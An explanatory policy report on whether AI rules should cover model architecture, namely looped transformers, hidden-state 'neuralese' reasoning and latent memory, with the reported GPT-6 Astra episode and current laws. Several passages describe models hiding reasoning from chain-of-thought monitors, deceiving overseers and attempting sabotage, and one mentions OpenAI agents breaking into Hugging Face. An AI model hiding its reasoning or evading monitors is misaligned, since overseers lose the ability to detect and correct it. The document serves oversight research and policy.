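# Should AI rules constrain model architecture as well as compute and evaluations?

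## What a rule on model architecture would govern

Most rules for advanced artificial intelligence apply to a model based on how much computation went into its training or how it performs in tests. Some researchers also want rules on a model's architecture, meaning the structure of its computation: its layers, the connections between them, and whatever it carries from one step to the next. The leading models now do much of their reasoning in written text, which their developers can read for signs of misbehaviour. Some designs would let a model do the same reasoning in numerical states that people cannot read. The question reached a wide public in September 2026 with a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops part of its computation internally. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explained this for general readers.

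### How a transformer writes

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers and passes those lists up through a stack of layers, always in the same order. Each layer draws in information from earlier tokens, which is called attention, and then reworks each token's list separately. Each list that a layer outputs is called a hidden state. The model uses the hidden state at the top of the stack to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and then picks one. It adds that token to the end of the text and feeds it into the bottom of the stack, and the layers run again to produce the next token.

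The model passes very little information from its upper layers back to its first layer. It stores intermediate results from earlier tokens in the KV cache, but *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a result from one layer is available only to the layers above it. A result from layer 30 can inform layer 31 of a later token, but never layer 1. Only the chosen token returns to the first layer. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts a token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at about 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as many.

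This limits how much a model can work out in one pass. A model with 60 layers can do a vast amount of work in parallel, but only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before. To go further, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back as text. That text is its chain of thought. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model engineering, gives the example of finding two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model writes that 5 and 5 have the right sum, works out that their product is 25, goes back, tries 3 and 7, and checks both conditions. A current model could probably solve a puzzle this small without writing anything, but not produce a long proof or a plan to break into a computer network.

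*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, bases a safety argument on this limit. On hard enough tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand what it writes there. The architecture makes the writing necessary, but the writing is readable because training on human text leads models to use words roughly as people do. No rule on architecture can guarantee that it stays readable. The paper also cautions that harmful reasoning short enough to fit between one token and the next may never appear in the text, and that a model may write innocent text while the incriminating part stays in its hidden states.

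### Recurrence

Recurrence means that a model runs the same layers again on their own output. In a looped transformer, this happens before the model produces each token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model released in July 2026, runs its full stack of 22 layers, then runs the stack again on the result. It therefore does 44 layers' worth of computation but stores the weights (the numbers set by training) for only 22. Another of Raschka's examples, ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B, runs 48 layers four times, which is equivalent to 192 layers. After the last pass, a looped model still produces an ordinary token, and it can still write out a chain of thought.

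How much a model can do without writing therefore depends on its total depth, not on whether it has a loop. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, observe that a developer could replace a 120-layer model with 60 layers run twice and get about the same depth. A developer can also greatly increase the depth by adding loops.

Recurrence can also run from token to token. A standard transformer discards its top hidden state once it has chosen a token. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues keeps that state, combines it with the chosen token, and feeds both in at the bottom. The model still produces readable text, but it can also carry a line of reasoning forward in the hidden state, which people can't read, for as long as it keeps generating. Over a thousand tokens, the state can go through the stack of layers a thousand times.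 In a looped transformer, every round ends at a token, so the unreadable chain of computation doesn't grow this way unless early layers can also use cached results from later ones. In that variant, Sheffield and colleagues note, the chain lengthens with every token.

### Latent reasoning

Latent reasoning, informally called "neuralese", is multi-step reasoning that a model carries out in its hidden states instead of in text. The standard example is Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2024. As *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains, ordinary chain of thought reduces every intermediate step to one word. Coconut instead feeds the hidden state straight back into the model in place of the next word. Given the puzzle about 10 and 21, a model of this kind could pass through several hidden states and then print "3 and 7", with no written steps for anyone to check. One hidden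 state can also, in principle, hold several candidate answers at once. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), which studies how to detect misaligned reasoning in these models, starts from the problem that their intermediate states have no inherent reading as text.

Recurrence and latent reasoning often go together, but a model can have either without the other. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) examined Huginn, a looped research model, on arithmetic problems with written reasoning suppressed. If Huginn reasoned in hidden steps, the intermediate results should have appeared in its states before the final answer. The study found no clear sequence of that kind. On a set of school mathematics problems, extra loops improved the score only marginally, far short of what models achieve by writing out their reasoning. Huginn is one early model, so the study shows only that a loop need not produce latent reasoning.

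Conversely, a rule against recurrence would miss abstract chain of thought, a 2026 technique that Sheffield and colleagues describe. Developers add new tokens to the model's vocabulary and train it to reason in them, without tying the tokens to any human meaning. The model still chooses tokens one at a time and needs no loop or hidden state fed back into it, but nobody can read the result as language.

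### Latent memory

Many AI systems already keep memories, mostly as text that people can read, such as notes about a user, a summary of a long session, or a message from one agent to another. Latent memory holds the same sort of information in the form of internal states.

A persistent memory bank is the clearest example of what an architecture rule would govern. An assistant that finishes a coding session on Monday could store some of its activations, the numbers its layers produced while working, and load them on Tuesday in place of written notes. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) show in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that if a model can take a stored item, process it further without writing text, and put it back, the amount of unreadable work behind that item has no fixed limit, however shallow the model is. Memory stored as readable text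 does not add unreadable work in this way.

Agents can also send each other hidden states and KV caches in place of messages, so an overseer who intercepted the traffic would find arrays of numbers rather than text. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026) lists half a dozen research systems that work this way.

The hardest case to classify is a model whose weights change while it works. In test-time training, a model adjusts its own weights many times during a single task, so by the last chapter of a long document, its weights hold information from the first. Sheffield and colleagues count this as opaque storage, though they accept that the classification is debatable. They do not count ordinary training that a company does between tasks, even on a model already in use, because that training is separate from the model's reasoning on any one problem.

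| Path of the information | Readable form | Unreadable form |
|---|---|---|
| From one reasoning step to the next | Written chain of thought | Hidden state fed back as input |
| From one session to a later one | Notes and summaries | Stored activations |
| From one agent to another | Text messages | Shared hidden states or caches |
| From the start of a task to its end | Text that stays in view | Weights that change during the task |

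### Compute, test results and design

A compute threshold imposes duties based on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A developer can estimate that number from the planned hardware and schedule, so the duties can begin before training does. But the number doesn't indicate how the finished model reasons. The same duties would apply to a standard transformer and a full-bandwidth one trained with the same amount of computation. Measuring the computation used to run the models wouldn't reveal the difference either, because Wang and colleagues report that feeding the hidden state back adds less than 1% to the work of generating each token.

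Evaluations deal with behaviour, which is closer to what people worry about. One proposal in the online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* would let companies use a model internally only if, even after a serious effort to bring out its abilities, it still fails to complete sophisticated sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any technique the company uses in practice, and the model could have any architecture. But companies have to train a model before they can test it, and one reply argues that after training is the worst time for a dispute, because staff have already put months of work into something they want to ship and redoing the run is extremely expensive. The proposer answers that concrete evidence of harm makes a design easier to withdraw.

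An architecture rule can apply before a model is trained. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that computes a bound on a model's unreadable depth in a few seconds, using only the code that defines the network. Sheffield and colleagues also ask for the training recipe and the settings planned for deployment, but a company has written those down too before it commits its hardware.

A single inspection before training would not be enough, because it would miss design choices made later. Wang and colleagues trained their models as ordinary transformers for most of the run, about the first three quarters in one schedule, and introduced the feedback channel only near the end. Raschka describes a looped model whose operator chooses the number of loops when running it, for example 8, 32 or 64. A company could also add a memory bank or a channel between agents to a model months after training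 it.

An architecture rule would also miss damage to monitorability from other sources. Monitorability is how reliably an overseer can detect and understand misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) study architecture as one of four influences on it, alongside pretraining, reinforcement learning and data generated by other models. A standard transformer whose written reasoning has decayed into gibberish would satisfy an architecture rule and still be hard to monitor.

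| Target of the rule | What an overseer examines | When it can act | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Operations used in training | Before training, from the plan | How the model reasons |
| Evaluations | Behaviour of a trained model | Late in training, after it, and in use | Behaviour that nobody thought to test |
| Architecture rule | Layers, connections, stored and shared states | Before training, and whenever the design or settings change | Loss of readable text through training |

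A government or a company can combine rules on architecture, compute and evaluations. The reply in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* suggests pairing a commitment on architecture with one on test results.

### From disclosure to prohibition

The mildest constraint would require a company to *disclose* to outsiders which relevant features its models have, but leave it free to choose those features. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks for regular, externally verified reports on whether a company's designs allow latent reasoning and whether its agents communicate or share memories in hidden states. The reports would cover products and internal prototypes at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

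A requirement to *measure and report* goes further, since the company must produce evidence it might not otherwise have gathered. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends standard tests of how clear and faithful a model's written reasoning is, with the results reported in the document that accompanies each model. Such a requirement could also cover a calculated figure for the depth of a design.

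Under a duty to *justify*, developers would have to record their decision to use an architecture and their reasons for it. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider whether to proceed with a new architecture that lacks a monitorable chain of thought, and document the decision if they release the model. Such a document might resemble *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), in which Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined a model that carries hidden states between steps and argued that it keeps most of the transparency of written reasoning.

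To *limit* an opaque feature is to allow it only within set bounds. A regulator might permit two loops but not twenty, or let a company study latent memory in a closed experiment but not use it in agents that can change the company's own code. A numerical limit needs a unit, and formal measures of depth could provide one for some features.

A rule could *prohibit* a class of designs. The reply in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* states the commitment as "do not train neuralese models". Another participant would ban only architectures whose chain of unreadable computation can grow without bound, arguing that this class can be defined exactly in mathematics. This narrower ban would allow Nanbeige's two loops but not a scaled-up Coconut.

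How strict a constraint is and who imposes it are separate choices. For example, companies could agree to an outright ban, while a statute could require only disclosure. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements. They argue that the right choice among these depends on the monitorability tax, which is what a developer gives up in performance or money to keep its models monitorable.

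## What laboratory frameworks and laws say about architecture now

Neither the leading companies' safety frameworks nor the laws of the European Union, California or New York forbid developers to build a model that reasons in hidden states. Companies mostly decide when to reassess a model based on its capabilities, while lawmakers mostly decide which models to cover based on the number of operations used in training. If the rules mention architecture at all, they only require developers to document it and show it to a regulator. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 strained these arrangements because outsiders learned of a design change from a news report and had no document to check it against.

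### Company frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks call for which tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which it calls Tracked Categories. OpenAI tests whether a model has reached a High or Critical level in each category, and each level requires its own safeguards. It runs these tests on every frontier model it plans to release, and on agents that substantially advance the frontier even if only its staff use them. It also reassesses an existing model when its conditions of use change so much that the earlier results no longer apply.

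That list does not include changes of architecture. If OpenAI doubled the number of loops in a model, the framework would require new safeguards only if tests showed that a dangerous ability had reached a new level. Adding a latent memory after release might count as a change in the conditions of use, but OpenAI itself would have to decide whether it did.

Astra shows how the triggers work. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore encrypted the model's saved weights, isolated it more strictly, extended monitoring, and required an alignment test before its staff could use it. OpenAI also disclosed there that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor,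 GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework has no threshold for monitorability, so OpenAI weighed the decline case by case and released the model on the grounds that Astra respected security and safety restrictions better than Sol.

Pachocki and colleagues call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. In March 2026 OpenAI promised that its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, would report how monitorable a model's chain of thought is and how well the model can control that text when instructed to. It also restated its commitment not to apply training pressure directly to the chain of thought. These commitments cover testing and training, so a company could keep all of them while adding any number of loops to a model's architecture.

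A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. It covers models that OpenAI has released. For the risk that a model circumvents oversight, it also covers some models that OpenAI uses only internally. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May, it said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead.

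Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, required a full assessment once a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms, so an architecture that got more ability out of the same hardware would have brought the next assessment forward, but one that only moved existing ability out of the written text would not have. Version 3, from February 2026, relies less on such mechanical triggers and more on risk reports, which Anthropic committed to publish every three to six months. The reports explain how a model's abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together.

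These reports rely partly on readable reasoning. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, published in October 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage was very low, citing tests of the model's goals, limits on its abilities, and the company's internal monitoring. Written reasoning helps testers look for hidden goals and helps monitors watch the model at work, so an opaque model would weaken the evidence from both. Readable text may still mislead people. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an online commentary, says Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had accidentally applied training pressure to the chain of thought. The commentary suggests this may be one reason earlier Claude models had much more control over their written reasoning than OpenAI's did.

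Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to making unreadable reasoning a threshold. The February 2025 version set two levels for "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to understand its situation and get around its overseers. At the first level, a model might significantly undermine human control if Google took no extra measures, so Google proposed automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. At the second, Google could no longer rule out that danger even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. A design that let a model plan in hidden states could push it to the second level, but Google would find this out by testing the trained model. Google later described this part of the framework as exploratory.

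xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, depends on test scores. To limit the risk of losing control of a model, the company required it to lie in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. A looped transformer and a standard one would face the same pass mark.

### The report on Astra and the reactions

On September 1, 2026, two days before Astra's release, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in the model, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of its development. *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described the technique as an innovation that improved performance but would lead the model to reveal less of its "thinking". The reporter, Amir Efrati, added that this was not necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself, but people inside OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry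 worried about what would happen if developers took the technique much further.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". But he noted that the details were not public, that the amount of opaque reasoning seemed limited, and that Astra probably still relied on its chain of thought, though less than before. He mainly feared that companies would keep scaling the technique until models reasoned almost entirely in hidden states. Greenblatt had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and he said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning.

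Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI "seems to be violating one of the few redlines" in the industry. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that several experts were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies could copy and extend the technique. Hashim reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, first reacted with a string of expletives.

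Adler's redline was a norm among researchers, and OpenAI had not written it into the Preparedness Framework. The closest thing to a written version was the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which asked developers only to consider and document a choice like OpenAI's, not to rule out loops. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote that paper, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, so OpenAI could hardly dismiss it as an outsider's demand.

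Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. Hashim explains that the number was reassuring because GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in a single step, so a model at most twice as deep must still write down much of its reasoning.

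The number is hard to check, though. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture when it released the model, so Pachocki was comparing one undisclosed figure with another. Outsiders also cannot tell from the number how much of Astra's depth comes from loops. That may make little difference to how easily Astra can be monitored today, but it matters for the future, because a company that already has a working loop may find it easier to run it more times.

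Hashim took Pachocki's figure to mean the depth of a single step. If that is right, the figure also doesn't show whether a hidden state passes from one token to the next. Pachocki's colleagues addressed that question separately. Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, said it was false that the company was using neuralese models. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper and then an OpenAI researcher, wrote that the day a leading lab trained a large recurrent model would be "one of the darkest" of the present AI era, and that it had not yet come.

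The reply persuaded many critics that Astra was a smaller departure than they had feared. Thomas Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, had called the report "very bad if true", but he called the clarification great news because the unreadable depth seemed to have grown only slightly. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but asked him to help set up an industry-wide standard with precise technical specifications, because other companies might not stop where OpenAI had.

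Others objected to how the argument had to be settled. Alex Mallen, another critic of the reported design, wrote that it had become harder for outsiders to know whether OpenAI was being safe. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has joined OpenAI, blamed the panic on a false claim but drew a similar lesson. He compared the episode to arguing on social media about a public company's finances instead of reading its audited accounts. He called for a law under which independent experts would examine architectural decisions and report to the government and the public.

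### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. OpenAI was still investigating why Astra could control its written reasoning so much better than earlier models, but was "quite confident" that architectural changes were not the cause.

OpenAI's denial in the card covers only control over the text that the model writes. The worry about recurrent depth is mainly that a model can do more without writing anything, which is called no-CoT capability. However, OpenAI found that the rise in control was correlated with the rise in no-CoT capability. On social media, Korbak went further than the card and attributed the whole drop in monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to architecture changes or direct pressure on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor*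 accepts that OpenAI believes this but doubts that it explains the whole drop, because the decline was much larger than past trends suggested and at least one architectural change pushed in the same direction. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing the design, and ideally they would also compare similar models trained with and without the loops.

In the card, OpenAI also promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* noted that the company did not explain how it might define the limit. Without a definition, nobody outside the company could tell whether a future model had exceeded it. A usable definition would have to specify a monitor, a set of tests and a score. For example,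 OpenAI could require that a monitor with access to both reasoning and actions catch 95% of sabotage attempts in a fixed set of tasks.

Even a precise limit of this kind would not be a rule on architecture. OpenAI wrote that it could maintain monitorability without the chain of thought, by monitoring a model's internal activations or training models to confess to misbehaviour. If those methods worked well enough, the company could build a model that reasons in hidden states and still keep its promise.

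Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, set out his own view three days after the release. OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment training works, he wrote, has been chain-of-thought monitoring, and its ability to rely on this is "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line around the reasoning that it tries to leave alone.
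- Models are getting better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

Architecture is not among them, but critics also expect recurrent depth to have the third effect. Pachocki wants company commitments such as the Preparedness Framework to become "widely mandated safety bars", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He did not propose limits on design.

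Kahn reported that Pachocki had also said OpenAI would share more details of Astra's architecture. But in the post that *Astra is hard to monitor* reproduces, Pachocki promised to write about why monitorability was declining for reasons unrelated to architecture. He did that in *An Alien Mind*, without describing Astra's design. The system card's section on data and training covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but doesn't give the number of layers or loops. OpenAI's log of changes up to September 29 lists no additions about architecture.

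The closest thing to the promised details is a study of what affects monitorability, which Pachocki and colleagues published on November 10. They report in its summary that "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a chain of thought. This supports the critics' general point about such reasoning, but the summary has no figure for Astra's depth or the effect of its loops.

OpenAI has moved towards checks that start earlier and involve outsiders. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company is working on a framework to codify this. Such a requirement could bring an architecture under review before a model is finished, which the tests in the Preparedness Framework usually do not.

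On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR, to examine its work from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. Such assessors could in principle confirm Pachocki's figure without publishing the design.

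By early December OpenAI was also proposing shared rules for the industry. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of agreed thresholds, and the first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggested tracking progress towards the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It did not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass the check.

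### The European Union

Public law reaches architecture more directly than the company frameworks do, though mostly as a matter of record-keeping.

| Law, code or bill | Main trigger | Architecture information required | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any general-purpose model, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Architecture, number of parameters, key design choices and the reasons for them | AI Office and national authorities, on request |
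| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Models with systemic risk, for companies that signed | Description of the architecture and of relevant changes in legibility | AI Office, in a report on each model |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | None by name | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations and more than $500 million in revenue | None by name | None |
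| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill) | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Detailed information on architecture | Department of Energy, on request |

The EU AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model is in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer whose model passes the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is an exception.

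The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria: the number of parameters, the training data, the computation used, the kinds of input and output, test results and level of autonomy, and the number of business customers and other users. The list does not mention recurrence, latent reasoning or monitorability. The number of parameters could also understate the effective size of a looped model such as Nanbeige4.2-3B, which uses the same layers more than once. The Commission can amend the criteria, so it could add unreadable depth without new legislation.

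Article 53 and Annex XI of the EU AI Act require the developer of a general-purpose model to keep an up-to-date technical file that it can give to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. The file must state the model's architecture and number of parameters and describe the key design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made". A developer that looped its model's layers would therefore have to record the loop and explain the choice. Some open-source models are exempt, but not those with systemic risk.

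This is a weak duty to justify. The developer has to give its reasons, but the Act does not rule out better performance as a sufficient reason for making a model harder to monitor. The public does not see the file, and the AI Office must protect trade secrets in what it collects. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter version, which includes the architecture.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a company that brings a model with systemic risk to market sends the AI Office a model report, which describes at a high level the model's architecture and how the model differs from the company's earlier ones. The company also reports changes that affect how well safeguards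 work, such as a chain of thought that has become less legible to humans. The Code also lists new architectures that greatly improve efficiency or capability as an example of what to report.

For Astra, the report to the AI Office is close to the disclosure critics were asking for on social media. Constantin said at the time that the 2025 paper's request for monitorability reporting has an official recipient in the AI Office. If OpenAI followed the Code in full, the office should have a description of Astra's architecture and an account of the loss of legibility. The public would not necessarily know, because companies publish only summaries of these reports, and only where the Code calls for it.

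The Code lets a company skip some of the assessment if its new model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, but not if the company knows of a difference in architecture that could foreseeably increase the risk. This is one of the few existing provisions under which a design change can by itself lead to more testing. The Code also lists transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning among possible safeguards, but only as an example of an emerging method, so companies need not adopt it.

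None of this prohibits a model architecture. The practices that the Act bans are uses of AI, such as social scoring. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models, including by requesting access to a model and its source code to evaluate it. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, and it can restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. The Commission could conceivably use these powers against a model that nobody can monitor, but it would have to base its case on the risk that the model poses, and the presence of a loop in the architecture would not be enough.

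### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, but most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what safeguards they use, and how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. Before releasing a model, they must publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and gives details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The report does not have to describe the model's architecture.

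The law does address oversight in other ways. A large developer's framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight, and the developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use. Developers must also report any incident in which a model, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A company can report only the deception it notices, so a model that is harder to monitor could lead to fewer incident reports without being any safer.

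SB 53 could still give legal force to an architecture limit that a company set for itself. A large developer must comply with its own published framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. If OpenAI wrote into its framework that no model would exceed twice GPT-4's depth, California could enforce that limit. The limit OpenAI mentioned in Astra's system card is too vague to enforce this way, and it's outside the framework. A company may also hesitate to make a precise promise if breaking it could lead to a fine, and it can revise its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

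As amended, New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that rule. It would have applied to any architecture, and a regulator might have argued that it covered a model that can't be monitored.

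A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require more disclosure. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. On request, they would have to hand over code, training data, weights and detailed information about the model's architecture. A developer that deployed a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department could then check a claim like Pachocki's directly, a power that neither California nor New York has explicitly given its regulators. The bill does not restrict any particular design, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

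## The case for limiting opaque architectures

Some safety researchers want a rule against training models that reason at length in hidden states. No law or company framework yet contains one. These researchers usually start from a 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, whose subtitle describes readable reasoning as "a new and fragile opportunity", but the paper recommends much less than a ban.

### What the 2025 paper asked for

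Korbak and colleagues distinguish a model's need to write down long reasoning from its tendency to do so. They doubt the tendency will last. A model that learns people are reading its reasoning could write less freely, and a training penalty on long reasoning could make it skip important steps. The need is more likely to last, because even a model with a hidden goal has to write down a long plan.

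"Chain of Thought Monitorability" lists four threats to readable reasoning. Three come from training and mostly change what a model writes: heavy reinforcement learning, direct training on the written reasoning, and indirect pressure on it. The fourth is new architectures, which could let a model reason without writing anything down. People who want a firm rule therefore concentrate on architecture.

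The paper's requests are modest. It asks developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. For example, developers "might" reconsider a new architecture without readable reasoning. But they might also accept a model that is slightly harder to monitor if supervising its reasoning made it much better aligned. The paper also warns that firm commitments to keep the chain of thought as it is could rule out better safety methods. That warning is about this kind of supervision, not hidden-state designs, but a ban on architectures would also be a firm commitment.

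Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper, so support for preserving readable reasoning is broad, but that doesn't imply support for a ban. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the paper, Korbak called a move away from transformers "probably most worrying" among the threats. Yet he said that most policy interventions have "complex trade-offs", and the only two he found clearly good were measuring monitorability and using the measurements in decisions. Anyone who wants a ban has to explain why weighing each case isn't enough.

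### Deciding before the training run

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed judging models by whether monitors can catch them committing sabotage. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, a discussion from August 2026, a respondent tentatively preferred this to having no commitment but also wanted a rule on architecture, "at least in the current regime of competitive frontier AI development".

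The respondent's first argument is headed "It is hard to win a fight when the model is trained". Staff want to ship what they have spent months building, and the evidence against shipping is a test result, which is easy to dispute. To run the test, staff first have to draw out the model's best attempt at sabotage, which Hubinger himself calls the trickiest part. Suppose the monitor misses 3% of attempts after a week of this work and 15% after a month. People who want to release the model can say that a month of coaching is unrealistic, and people who don't can say that a week is too little. They may have the same argument over each later model.

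Under Hubinger's proposal, a company that fails the test can improve its monitoring or undo whatever made the model harder to monitor. The respondent doubts either would work well in practice. Someone has to judge whether the improved monitoring is good enough, and the respondent expects "the decision will always be strongly biased in favor of deploying". Undoing an architectural change means repeating the training run, so a company would probably look for a "half-way" solution, such as a little fine-tuning to "fix" the finished model.

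Astra's release fits this prediction, since OpenAI shipped the model despite the fall in monitorability. But OpenAI gave a safety argument for the release, and we can't tell from one case whether commercial pressure affected the company's judgement. The timing argument depends on companies being more willing to give up a design before the main training run than after it. That seems likely, given the cost of a second run. But companies try out designs on smaller models first, so staff may be attached to an architecture long before the main run begins.

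### Harm that appears too late

Hubinger answered that it is easier to get a design withdrawn once there is clear evidence that it makes models harder to monitor. The respondent agreed that evidence would help but doubted that it would arrive in time. The first model with a new architecture might be about as good at hidden reasoning as earlier models, but that ability might then improve faster from one generation to the next.

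To illustrate the difficulty, suppose we measure hidden reasoning by the longest task a model can do without writing anything, counted in the minutes a person would need to do it. Suppose also that this figure doubles every year in ordinary models and every six months in models with the new design.

| Time after the switch | Ordinary design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
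| 6 months | 7 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1 year | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 2 years | 20 minutes | 80 minutes |

A test of the first model would find nothing wrong. After six months a gap would appear, but the company could attribute it to better training data, especially if it had no ordinary model of the same size for comparison. After two years the gap would be obvious, but the company would already have built several generations of models on the new design. The respondent fears that developers would be "too locked into the architecture for this battle to be winnable", and concludes that "the best time to have the battle is now".

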